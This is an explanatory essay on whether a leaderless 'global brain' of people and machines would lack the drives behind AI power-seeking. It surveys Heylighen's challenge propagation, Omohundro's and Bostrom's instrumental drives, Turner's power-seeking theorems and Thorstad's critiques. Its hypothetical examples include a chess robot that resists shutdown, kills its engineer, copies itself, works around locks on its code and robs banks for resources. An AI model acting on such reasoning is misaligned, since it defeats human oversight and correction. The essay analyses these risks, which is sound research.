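# Would a distributed global brain lack the drives behind AI power-seeking?

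## The claim, who makes it, and the terms it uses

The global brain is the network that people, software and machines form through the internet, seen as one problem-solving system. Researchers around the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, above all its founding director Francis Heylighen, expect intelligence beyond the human level to arise in that network. Much writing on AI risk is instead about a stand-alone superintelligence, a single AI system that is far more intelligent than humans and acts on its own goals. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom fear that such a system, whatever its goals, would try to stay in existence, gather resources and keep its goals intact, at humans' expense.

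The Brussels picture may offer a way out of this worry. A network with nobody in charge may have no goal of its own, and a system without a goal has no reason to seek survival or resources as means to one. This argument is appealing but surprisingly hard to find written out in full.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than the internet. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* sorts its ancestors into three groups: people who saw society as an organism, people who wanted a universal store of knowledge, and people who expected a higher level of consciousness. The philosopher Herbert Spencer belongs to the first group. Writing from 1876 on, he described a society as something that grows and whose parts come to depend on one another. But he noted that consciousness runs through all the members of a society, whereas a small part of an animal's body does its feeling and thinking,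 and he considered this a large difference. The safety argument rests on much the same contrast.

In 1935, the Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet imagined a machine that would record everything as it happened and let anyone consult the record from an armchair, on a personal screen. H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia in 1938. The Jesuit paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected humanity to join in a single layer of thought, and the British physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" for a plainer version of Teilhard's vision in a 1982 book.

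Heylighen criticizes all of them. The organism school overlooks conflict, the encyclopedists trust too much in planning, and those who predict a higher consciousness never explain how or why the new level would appear. He also concedes that humanity is not yet a superorganism (an organism whose parts are themselves organisms), because cooperation attracts free riders, who take without giving. His remedy is pressure to conform. A shared culture exerts this pressure on free riders, and communication technology extends it across the world.

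He draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems, and on evolution by variation and selection to explain the mechanism. In 1996 he and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms for a web that would learn from its users. Links that people often follow one after another grow stronger, roughly as connections between neurons strengthen with use, and eventually a single link replaces the chain. His favourite working example is Wikipedia, where each edit leaves a trace that prompts somebody else to improve the page, and no editor-in-chief assigns the work.

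Also in 1996, Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a mailing list that most of the active researchers joined. A first workshop met in Brussels in 2001. The Global Brain Institute followed in 2012, according to the editorial *Wiring the global brain* (2019). Two of its researchers, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, gave the group its most radical account of intelligence in *Open Ended Intelligence: The individuation of Intelligent Agents* (2015). They object to the usual definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, because it takes both the agent and its goals for granted.

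### The terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal or a program. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so that one can describe the agent's choices as seeking the highest number.

Suppose a woman is choosing between two trains to her sister's wedding. Arriving before the ceremony has a utility of 10, arriving only for the dinner 4, and missing everything 0. The early train has a 95 percent chance of getting her there for the ceremony and otherwise gets her there for the dinner. Its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. The late train has a 60 percent chance of making the ceremony and otherwise arrives for the dinner, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. She takes the early train because its expected utility is higher.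 These numbers are a compact description of what she prefers and how strongly, and she need not have any of them in her head.

For a woman travelling to a wedding, being there is her final goal, which she wants for its own sake. The ticket, the money for it, a charged phone and good health are instrumental goals, which she wants as means. If she were travelling to a job interview instead, her final goal would be different, but she would still need the money, the phone and her health. Writers on AI risk use "convergent instrumental drives", or "drives" for short, to mean instrumental goals that serve almost any final goal, above all survival and resources. Power-seeking is the broader notion of gaining or keeping the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

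The Brussels group also uses the terms "distributed intelligence" and "challenge." Heylighen defines both in *The Global Brain*, the abstract of a talk he gave in Vienna in 2015. Distributed intelligence is problem-solving ability that sits in no single person or computer and emerges from the coordinated interactions of many. A challenge is a situation, either a problem or an opportunity, that prompts an agent to act. Challenges pass between nodes, which can be people, programs or devices.

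### Why Heylighen thinks it must be a network

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers carefully analyzed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Heylighen responded in 2012 with *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, whose title refers to a thought experiment about a brain that scientists keep alive in a tank, cut off from the world. He argued that intelligence needs a body and rich contact with its surroundings, so a program that improves itself in isolation will not become superhumanly intelligent. He also argued that designers cannot simply install values in such a program. He concluded that superhuman intelligence can exist only if it is distributed over a network of people and their machines.

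He had put the case more mildly in an interview with Goertzel from about 2011, available on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He granted that a local AI with general abilities would be useful, but doubted that it could solve many real-life problems without the enormous stock of data that people have put on the net. He argued that a system can solve more problems the more contact it has with a complex and changing environment. The only practical way he saw "at the moment" to maximise that contact was to use everybody with a smartphone, plus sensors in the surroundings, as the system's eyes and hands. He thought it was a hardware detail whether the software ran on a few machines or on the whole internet. He expected a near-term transition to a radically higher level of intelligence, but not near-term superintelligent, autonomous computers.

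The forecast about stand-alone AI has held up only in part. The organisation METR measures each model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it can complete on its own half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers its test unreliable beyond 16 hours. The tasks are mostly software work, and completing them does not amount to superintelligence. Still, a system without a body is doing two days' skilled work by itself, which is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence needs a body. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, had already classed the chatbots of that time as general intelligences, though lopsided ones that she calls savants.

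Heylighen's point about data has held up much better. Today's models learned from text and code that people had put online, so in that sense they did grow out of the network. But a system can learn from the network's data and then act alone. The claim that superhuman intelligence *must* be distributed therefore looks weak, though the possibility that it *may* be is about as open as before.

### The argument in four steps

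The safety argument runs as follows.

1. Superhuman intelligence will be a network that coordinates people and machines.
2. Such a network has no central utility function.
3. The drives to survive, gather resources and keep one's goals come from having a utility function.
4. So the network will lack those drives.

The steps come from different writers, and the numbered form is a reconstruction. Goertzel comes closest to stating them all together in his 2015 article on Bostrom, but he poses the conclusion as a question.

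In the abstract of "Return to Eden?" (2013), reproduced in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen says that superhuman intelligence will spread across all the people and artifacts that the internet connects instead of concentrating in one AI system. In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), an exchange in the collection *The End of the Beginning*, a commentator responding to a paper on the global brain calls its benevolent version plausible but sees no strong argument that it is likely. He says single AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before any such network flourished. His objection is about which will arrive first, not whether networks can be intelligent, and METR's figures make the question of timing more pressing than it was in 2015.

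The support for the second step is thinner. Heylighen writes that no individual, organisation or machine controls the global brain. In the IEET interview he added a structural reason. The human brain can broadcast only one hard problem at a time to all its specialised parts, so conscious thought runs in sequence. He saw no particular reason for the global brain to develop such a bottleneck, since billions of people and computers can work on many hard problems in parallel. Goertzel suspected that problems far beyond any single human would create a bottleneck, and he had himself proposed an advanced AI as the network's central workspace. Heylighen replied that the matter deserved more investigation.

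A system without a controller can still have a common aim, just as everyone in a leaderless crowd leaving a stadium wants to get out. Weinbaum and Veitas come closer to what the step requires, because they deny that intelligence has to begin from a given goal. But they write about intelligence in general, and they expect goals to form along the way. Heylighen credits the mature global brain with something very like a utility function. He expects it to acquire godlike attributes in a "pragmatic version", including omnibenevolence, "aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number".

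The third step draws on Bostrom, who holds that certain instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The conclusion requires that these drives come only from having a utility function, so that an agent without one lacks them. Bostrom's thesis doesn't support that, just as the fact that smokers cough doesn't show that a non-smoker has no cough.

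Goertzel (2015) partly supports the claim in *Superintelligence*, a review article that shares its main title with Bostrom's book. He complains that Bostrom and his ally Eliezer Yudkowsky treat the dangers of reward-maximising AI as dangers of AI in general. If he is right, the usual argument for the drives does not apply to other kinds of systems, though they might still acquire the drives in some other way.

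As for the conclusion, Goertzel asks in the same article what motivations a "distributed mind-network" would have, and answers that they would "perhaps" go well beyond guarding its own boundaries and accumulating resources. But the network he describes consists of future superintelligences that have fused, not of people and machines on the internet. Heylighen contrasts his optimistic scenario with gloomy predictions about "superintelligent robots", but he argues that the pessimists neglect the promises and limitations of self-organisation, and does not appeal to utility functions. His favourite comparison even suggests the opposite conclusion. *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen, 2017) describes the information network as a nervous system for a social superorganism, and organisms are the standard example of things that keep themselves alive and take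 in resources to do it.

Cortese (2014) proposes a related safeguard in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*. A self-improving AI would raise human intelligence to match its own at every step, so that nobody ever gets far ahead of anybody else. He offers this as a way to avoid the problem of designing a top-level utility function that survives repeated self-modification. Safety would come from a rough balance of power among agents who may each want a great deal, and that balance would not make a network safe once it had become much more capable than its members.

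### The dangers Heylighen did foresee

Heylighen is an optimist, but he also sees dangers, and the abstract of "Return to Eden?" lists the four he considers most important. The first is cascading failure, where dense connections let a fault in one place bring down others. The second is "psychological parasites", which spread among people and make them lose touch with reality. The third is that people may lose abilities through a passive and unnatural way of life, and the fourth is that changes that come too fast may provoke a conservative backlash. Because the system is non-linear (small causes can have large effects), he thinks nobody can predict the exact impact of such disturbances. He recommends precautions, including a "global immune system".

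None of the four dangers is power-seeking. Three are effects on people's minds, bodies and politics, and the fourth, the cascade, is a breakdown. The network itself does not gather resources or resist correction in any of them.

Goertzel did raise the question of power in the IEET interview. He said that our surroundings already shape us without our noticing, but that being shaped by a well-organised, goal-oriented global brain would be different, and that people might still feel free while being less so. Heylighen replied that culture already makes most of our decisions for us, that a global brain could at least record why it recommends what it does, and that people will get as much or as little freedom as they want. When Goertzel pointed out that Google does not explain its rankings, Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle, since it makes self-serving manipulation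 hard to detect.

Some years later Heylighen co-authored a much darker description. *The Human Takeover* (Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the existing social, economic and political system as a control mechanism that "subsumes human minds, steers their will and automates their thinking". In the paper's account, society has already carried out the takeover that people fear from AI, and AI might help people get free. This is awkward for the safety argument because, like the global brain, the system described has no central controller, yet by the paper's account it has a great deal of power over people.

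### Who holds related views now

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research told a Harvard audience in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that no individual can. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that engineers who separate digital systems from people make them dangerous, because the systems lack the feedback they need "to maintain homeostasis" (keep their own condition stable), and useless, because they have no place in production. Like Heylighen, he prefers networks of people and machines, but not for the reason that the four steps give. On his account, collective systems are safe because they regulate themselves, and a self-regulating system has at least one tendency that looks like a drive.

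Goertzel has moved closer to Heylighen on the first step. In the interview he predicted that AI minds would come to dominate the global brain and eventually leave the human part of it behind. In *The Consciousness Explosion*, he now expects the global brain to be what becomes superintelligent, "rather than any individual AGI software system or robot" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities). He imagines that it will contain powerful AI systems, each with its own goal system, that cooperate closely and may even merge for a while. The network's strongest nodes would therefore have goals even if the network as a whole had none. Shapira's recorded debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, presents him as arguing for "decentralized acceleration".

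Others in this circle are drawn to the idea for political reasons. In a 2016 paper on the global brain, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, Cadell Last objects to the idea that small elite groups should develop advanced technology in secret under something like a global state. That objection doesn't depend on any view about utility functions.

Schneider uses the same name for something that alarms her. Her global brains form when very capable AI systems link up with users, cloud platforms and connected devices, and she expects them to "evolve goals and exhibit agential behaviors". She thinks there could be several, perhaps including one that grows out of a single company's services, such as Google's. She particularly worries that AI products from different firms may organise themselves into larger, opaque systems that the usual alignment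 methods do not address, because those methods work on one model at a time. She thinks a global brain will probably exist within five to ten years, and that it is hard to tell whether one already does, since it could have hidden capacities.

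## Why a goal-directed AI is expected to seek power

The third step of the safety argument is that the drives come from having a utility function. Judging this step requires knowing why people came to expect the drives. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning in 2008, and Bostrom turned it into a general thesis about intelligent agents in 2012.

### From a goal to its means

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses a robot whose only goal is to play good chess as its main example, to show that drives can arise even from a harmless goal. Omohundro calls these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his lecture on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition applies regardless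 of how engineers build the system.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) starts from the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to count grains of sand. Even then, Bostrom argues, we could predict some of its instrumental goals.

Survival is the simplest case. A robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a wish to live. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that if the robot expects its engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, because its utility function counts only chess games. It also has a reason to keep copies of itself in several places. Bostrom adds the condition that the goal must extend some way into the future. He also points out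 that software can copy itself and change bodies, so the survival of a particular machine may matter little as long as something continues to pursue the same goal.

The robot therefore has reason to protect its goal. If someone reprogrammed it to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a worse outcome by the goal it has now. Bostrom considers protecting one's goals in one sense a more fundamental motive than survival, but he allows exceptions. An agent may adopt promise-keeping as a new final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It may also discard a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. Omohundro adds that a system would rather accept a partial change of goals than be destroyed.

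Self-improvement follows similarly. Developing a better algorithm takes resources once but improves every later game. A careless rewrite could alter the goal, so Omohundro expects such a system to study itself closely first and to write its goals down explicitly. He doubts that engineers can prevent any of this. If they lock the robot out of its own code, he expects it to treat the lock as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another program to do the forbidden computation. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. A node in a well-run network is in a somewhat similar position, since it can get answers from its neighbours.

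Bostrom lists better technology as a separate goal because it lets an agent produce more of whatever it values from the same inputs. Omohundro describes a similar drive towards efficiency, which leads a system to shift resources among its parts until an extra unit would do equal good in each. Bostrom notes that an agent must also weigh the benefits of a new technique against the effort of learning it and combining it with the old ones.

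The last drive is to acquire resources. More computing power would improve the robot's chess, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both, by robbing banks if necessary. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently advanced agent could use matter and energy for almost any goal, even one that looks modest. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, because even a tiny gain in certainty is worthwhile if it has nothing better to do.

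Bostrom's strongest claims about resources concern a "singleton", a superintelligent agent without serious rivals. An agent in a network of many would normally have rivals, and those of similar strength may already have taken everything within its reach. Bostrom concedes that other powerful agents complicate the reasoning in ways we do not fully understand.

These steps all have the same form, which is easiest to see in Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. Each combines a goal with a fact about the world, such as that more resources help a system play better chess, and derives a recommendation. The goal alone does not imply the recommendation. Omohundro acknowledges that a robot whose goal is to be off has no reason to survive once it is off, though he thinks such "perverse" goals are irrelevant to most real systems.

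Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return serves many human goals because it averts trouble, but we would not normally say that people have a drive to do it. On his account, the drives are conclusions an agent reaches by reasoning about means and ends.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of agents that act to gain reward. Each process has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

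To measure how much power a given state affords, they take the reward that an agent starting there could collect and average it over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy collects from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent has no control over it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

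Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or move to a hub, from which it can go to one of three end states, A, B or C, and remain there. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and we know nothing else about its goals. We therefore draw the values of the four end states (shutdown, A, B and C) independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each end state then has a 1/4 probability of being the most valuable. Shutting down is the best choice only if shutdown is the most valuable, so moving to the hub is the best choice with probability 3/4, whatever the shape of the distribution.

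If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of shutdown is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the power of the hub is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. If the hub led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be the best choice 99 times out of 100.

Turner and colleagues' argument works without the random draws. Take any four numbers, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, and assign them to the four end states in all 24 possible orders. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and the hub is the better choice in the other 18. They prove that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open in this sense. Roughly, if one branch of the model contains a copy of everything that another branch offers, under different labels, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. They illustrate the theorem with the video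 game Pac-Man. If the player turns left, a ghost kills him and ends the game, but if he stays alive he can reach thousands of other outcomes. So most reward functions, however little they resemble the game's usual score, make it best to avoid the ghost in the long run.

The theorem covers optimal policies in models with finitely many states, and the team acknowledges that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. The team extrapolates from the theorem to conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. It says it does not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower anyone else.

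Another weakness of the small case is that it treats all end states alike, which designers will not do. Suppose they manage to fix the value of shutdown at 0.9, while A, B and C still get random values between 0 and 1. The hub is then the best choice only if at least one of the three exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. But with 99 end states behind the hub, the probability rises above 99.99 percent. Whether good design removes the worry therefore depends on how many options the agent has and whether it is reasonable to treat their values as independent draws.

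### Choosers that maximise nothing

The arguments so far assume that the agent is a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They simplify Pac-Man to three outcomes: being killed by the ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four.

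They then identify a property, which they call retargetability, that gives other ways of choosing the same lopsided count. A way of choosing has settings, which for a maximiser are the values it attaches to outcomes. It is retargetable if every combination of settings that leads to death can be rearranged into one that leads to survival. If each fatal combination can be rearranged into n different survival combinations, and no two fatal combinations share any of these, then at least n times as many combinations lead to survival as to death.

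A maximiser is retargetable, and so are a player that picks an outcome at random and one that obeys a six-position dial and dies only when the dial is at 1. A "stubborn" player that heads for the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue that the training of AI systems is retargetable, because a different reward produces different behaviour, and that it becomes more so as training methods improve. They speculate that such training may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

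A network might well fit the definition. In Heylighen and Bollen's self-learning web, for example, the users' habits are in effect the settings, because other links would have grown strong if users had followed them. If what a network ends up doing depends on what its members want, and it has many more ways to continue than to end, then most patterns of wants may lead it to continue. The theorem would not apply to a network that reaches the same state whatever its members want, just as it does not apply to the stubborn player. Making this precise would require a list of the network's possible outcomes and settings, which is far harder to draw up for the internet than for Pac-Man.

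Even where the theorem applies, it shows less than the term "power-seeking" suggests. The random player survives two times out of three because two of the three outcomes involve staying alive. If we blocked its way to the apple, it would not look for another route, whereas the kind of drive that worries Omohundro includes looking for one. Retargetability shows that a system can tend towards survival without maximising anything, but it does not show that the system would resist attempts to stop it.

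### How strong are the drives?

Philosophers have attacked both the informal argument and the theorems, David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University at greatest length. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power, and, most strongly, that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

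The usual answer is that training may fail to instil such scruples. For example, an AI agent that researchers had trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that small failures of this kind will happen, but thinks that more capable systems with broader training will make fewer of them. He told the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what it would do with tools and a long task. It does suggest that the main difficulty will not be getting AI to understand human morality.

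Thorstad's best argument against the theorems is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which can be applied to the small case above. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with ten rooms that the agent can never leave, where all it does is count sheep. There are now thirteen end states, and by the same reasoning there is a 10/13 chance, or about 77 percent, that the agent's best choice is to count sheep. If that reasoning is right, engineers can make agents harmless by building more rooms. If it is wrong, presumably because a clever agent would see that the rooms are all alike and value them alike, then we can infer little from the number of end states about what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

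Thorstad also doubts that the rearrangements have much to do with real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of those values would favour some crime, but that doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing shaped all the values together. The same reply applies to the 99 end states behind the hub, whose values the calculation treated as independent.

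Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Elstner concedes in an online discussion that the theorems describe selection from a whole collection of possible agents, and do not prove that any given agent will seek power. He adds that later work by Victoria Krakovna bears more directly on individual trained agents.

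Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), describes a model of the resource drive by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of the utility it gets from each. The agent prefers to drain any region to which it is indifferent if it can put the resources to better use elsewhere. This result is unsurprising, and the model cannot settle the more important question of whether an AI system would be indifferent to the region where people live.

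In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow picks an agent's desires at random and uses decision theory to find out which choices they tend to favour. He finds a bias towards preserving one's own desires, as Bostrom would expect, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, the only other bias Gallow finds is towards keeping options open, and disempowering humanity might not even serve that, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. So if we assume nothing about an AI system's goals, we get a rather cautious agent, and we need further assumptions to predict that it would try to disempower humanity.

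Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require even the preservation of goals. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it, but an agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, and so does not fail in this way. This seems right about what rationality demands, but it is less convincing as a prediction about Omohundro's chess robot, which decides whether to change its goal while it still has the original one. The robot compares a future in which it also plays checkers with one in which it does not, and the second contains more chess, so it would keep its goal. This prediction fails for systems that do not compare futures at all, and Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift.

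Another difficulty is that convergence arguments take for granted what it means for a resource to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers whether promoting a goal means making it more probable or fitting it in some way, and argues that neither reading supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

These criticisms weaken the case that AI would cause a catastrophe much more than the case that it would have these drives. Hardly anyone denies that a capable planner with a long-term goal has some reason to keep operating and to keep its options open. But to the extent that the critics are right, the safety advantage of a global brain is also smaller, because a network without these drives is not much safer than a stand-alone superintelligence with only mild ones.

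### What a system must be like

The reasoning about the chess robot applies only to a system with certain features.

- Its aims have to last. If its goal changes every hour, resources that it could use next year are no help to it.
- It needs foresight. The robot has to understand that a hand on the plug means no more chess.
- It has to choose its actions by their expected results. A system that merely repeats its habits may know that a habit is ruinous and carry on regardless.
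- There has to be a boundary between the system and the rest of the world, or else it is unclear what would have to survive and whose resources would have to grow.

The boundary of an agent is hard to draw even for ordinary software. Bostrom imagines a population of programs that copy themselves and swap memories and skills, and thinks it might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. He suggests that we could tell the processes in it apart by their final goals. This wouldn't work for a network that people and devices join and leave all day if the network has no final goals.

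Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more careful list, and says he wants to avoid relying on models of utility maximisation. He is concerned with systems that meet three conditions. The first is advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world. His examples, reported in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military and political strategy. The second is agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what they would gain from having power over people and their surroundings.

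He then argues in steps, giving each a probability. By 2070, such systems will be feasible and people will have strong incentives to build them. Building systems that behave as intended will be much harder than building ones that merely look attractive to deploy. Some of the faulty systems will seek power, and humanity will eventually lose control, which he considers an existential catastrophe.

A network of people and machines could easily meet Carlsmith's capability condition, but it is less clear that the network itself would plan or have strategic awareness. Many of its members do both, including governments, companies and some AI systems, though that doesn't mean the network makes plans of its own. The Brussels group could therefore argue that the network will lack drives because it doesn't plan, which is a better argument than the one about utility functions. They would then have to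 show that a network can solve superhumanly hard problems without planning.

### The gap in the third step

Even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right that maximisers develop these drives, the argument that a global brain would be safe because it is not a maximiser also depends on the claim that only maximisers develop them. Without that claim, the argument is an example of denying the antecedent.

Omohundro himself does not limit the drives to systems with a utility function. In the 2016 post he writes that they apply to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies and insect hives. None of these has a single mind that could hold a utility function. Carlsmith makes his whole case for power-seeking without assuming a utility function, and Turner and Tadepalli find a tendency towards survival in a player whose choices are set by an adjustable parameter.

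Having a utility function doesn't guarantee the drives either. The woman on her way to her sister's wedding has one, and she wants only enough money for a train ticket. The chess robot is dangerous because it wants one thing without limit, looks far ahead and cares about nothing else. A system that is content with very little can also have a utility function.

Omohundro argues that systems begin with vague and conflicting goals and acquire a utility function under pressure. In the AGI-08 talk, he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. He summarises a theorem in economics as showing that any agent either behaves as if it maximised some expected utility or can be exploited through inconsistencies like this one. Competitors look for such weaknesses and profit from them, so a system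 that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove them before others exploit them. If he is right, today's network could acquire a utility function later, even if it has none now.

His account leaves room for an exception. He remarks that when an agent consists of many components, conflict between individually rational parts often makes the whole irrational. A network of rival companies and governments is full of such conflicts, and nobody can rewrite it from the top. It might go round in circles indefinitely. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, notes more generally that it may not be obvious that even a single advanced AI would behave like an expected utility maximiser.

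A weaker version of the third step does hold. If a network has no lasting aims and doesn't choose its actions by their expected results, the chess robot's reasoning gives us no grounds to expect drives in it. But there may be other grounds. Omohundro's list of systems with drives also includes bacteria, which take in resources and copy themselves without predicting or comparing the results of their actions.

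## How challenge propagation works

Whether a global brain has lasting aims and chooses its actions by their expected results depends on how it works. Heylighen explains how it works with a theory he calls challenge propagation. He published it as an institute working paper in 2012 and returned to it in *Challenge Propagation* (2014), an article in the *Spanda Journal*.

### From one agent to the next

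Heylighen follows a single challenge as it passes through a crowd of agents, any of whom may act on it. Theories of problem solving usually follow a single agent as it searches among possible solutions until it finds one that works.

Suppose a café's fridge breaks down and the owner moves the milk to a neighbour's fridge. The milk is safe, but her fridge is still broken, so in Heylighen's vocabulary she has "relaxed" the challenge without resolving it. She then posts the fridge's error code on a repair forum. A retired engineer in another town recognises the code and tells her which part has failed, but he has no spare. A shop has the part, and her cousin knows how to fit it. None of these people could have repaired the fridge alone, and nobody planned the order in which they contributed.

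Everyone who acted gained something. The owner can keep her milk cold again, the shop made a sale, and the engineer may have enjoyed being right. The same breakdown was a problem for the café and an opportunity for the shop, which is why Heylighen uses one word, "challenge", for both. He describes a challenge by its valence (positive or negative), prospect, mystery and difficulty.

The last step is learning. Next time something breaks, the owner will probably go straight to the same forum and shop. Over many breakdowns and owners, the routes that work get used more and the others fall out of use, so the network gets better at repairing fridges even if none of its members does.

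A working fridge has a clear value to the café owner, but an admiring review of the article on an Athabasca University site, *challenge propagation towards a theory of distributed intelligence and the global brain*, finds it hard to say what anything could be worth to a collective, apart from its usefulness to the members. The reviewer also points out that a challenge needs a subject, somebody whose challenge it is. If every challenge belongs to some member, the theory can describe a very capable network with no wants of its own, as the second step of the safety argument requires. But then "the network solved a problem" only means that some member's problem went away.

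### Brains and ant trails

Heylighen presents his theory as an extension of spreading activation, a mechanism in neural networks that psychologists also use to model memory. Each node stands for a neuron or a concept, and each link has a strength. An active node passes activation to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. Suppose hearing the word "bread" gives its node an activation of 1. If the link from bread to butter has a strength of 0.8, butter gets an activation of 0.8. If the link from butter to milk has a strength of 0.6, milk gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Which concept comes to mind next depends on where most of the activation collects.

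Activation is only a number, but a challenge has content, which agents change as they handle it. The café owner passed on an error code, and the engineer passed back the name of a part. Heylighen's agents also have needs, so they gain or lose from what reaches them, whereas activation doesn't help or harm a node for butter.

Challenges can travel directly from one agent to another, as when the owner phones her cousin, or by stigmergy, in which agents leave traces in a shared medium and other agents respond to them. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the concept in 1959 to explain how termites build their nests. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) restates it as a process in which one agent's work leaves a trace that stimulates further work, by the same agent or by others. This keeps the tasks in the right order without planning, because a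 termite, for example, can add a roof only to a pillar that is already there.

Ant trails show how a medium can even solve a problem. An ant that finds food lays a scented chemical, a pheromone, on its way home, and other ants tend to follow the scent. If two paths lead to the same food and a round trip takes two minutes on one and four on the other, an ant can make 30 trips an hour on the short path but only 15 on the long one. The short path therefore soon smells more strongly and draws more ants, while the scent on the long path evaporates. The colony ends up on the short path although no ant has compared the two.

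Heylighen distinguishes two kinds of trace. In marker-based stigmergy, the trace is a separate signal, like the ants' pheromone. In sematectonic stigmergy, it is the work itself, like a half-built nest. Wikipedia, his favourite example, has both. An editor deliberately leaves a "citation needed" tag as a signal, while an article that breaks off after its subject's childhood prompts somebody to write the rest. In *Stigmergy*, a recent essay for general readers, Heylighen expects the concept of stigmergy to become as indispensable as older ideas that people now use every day.

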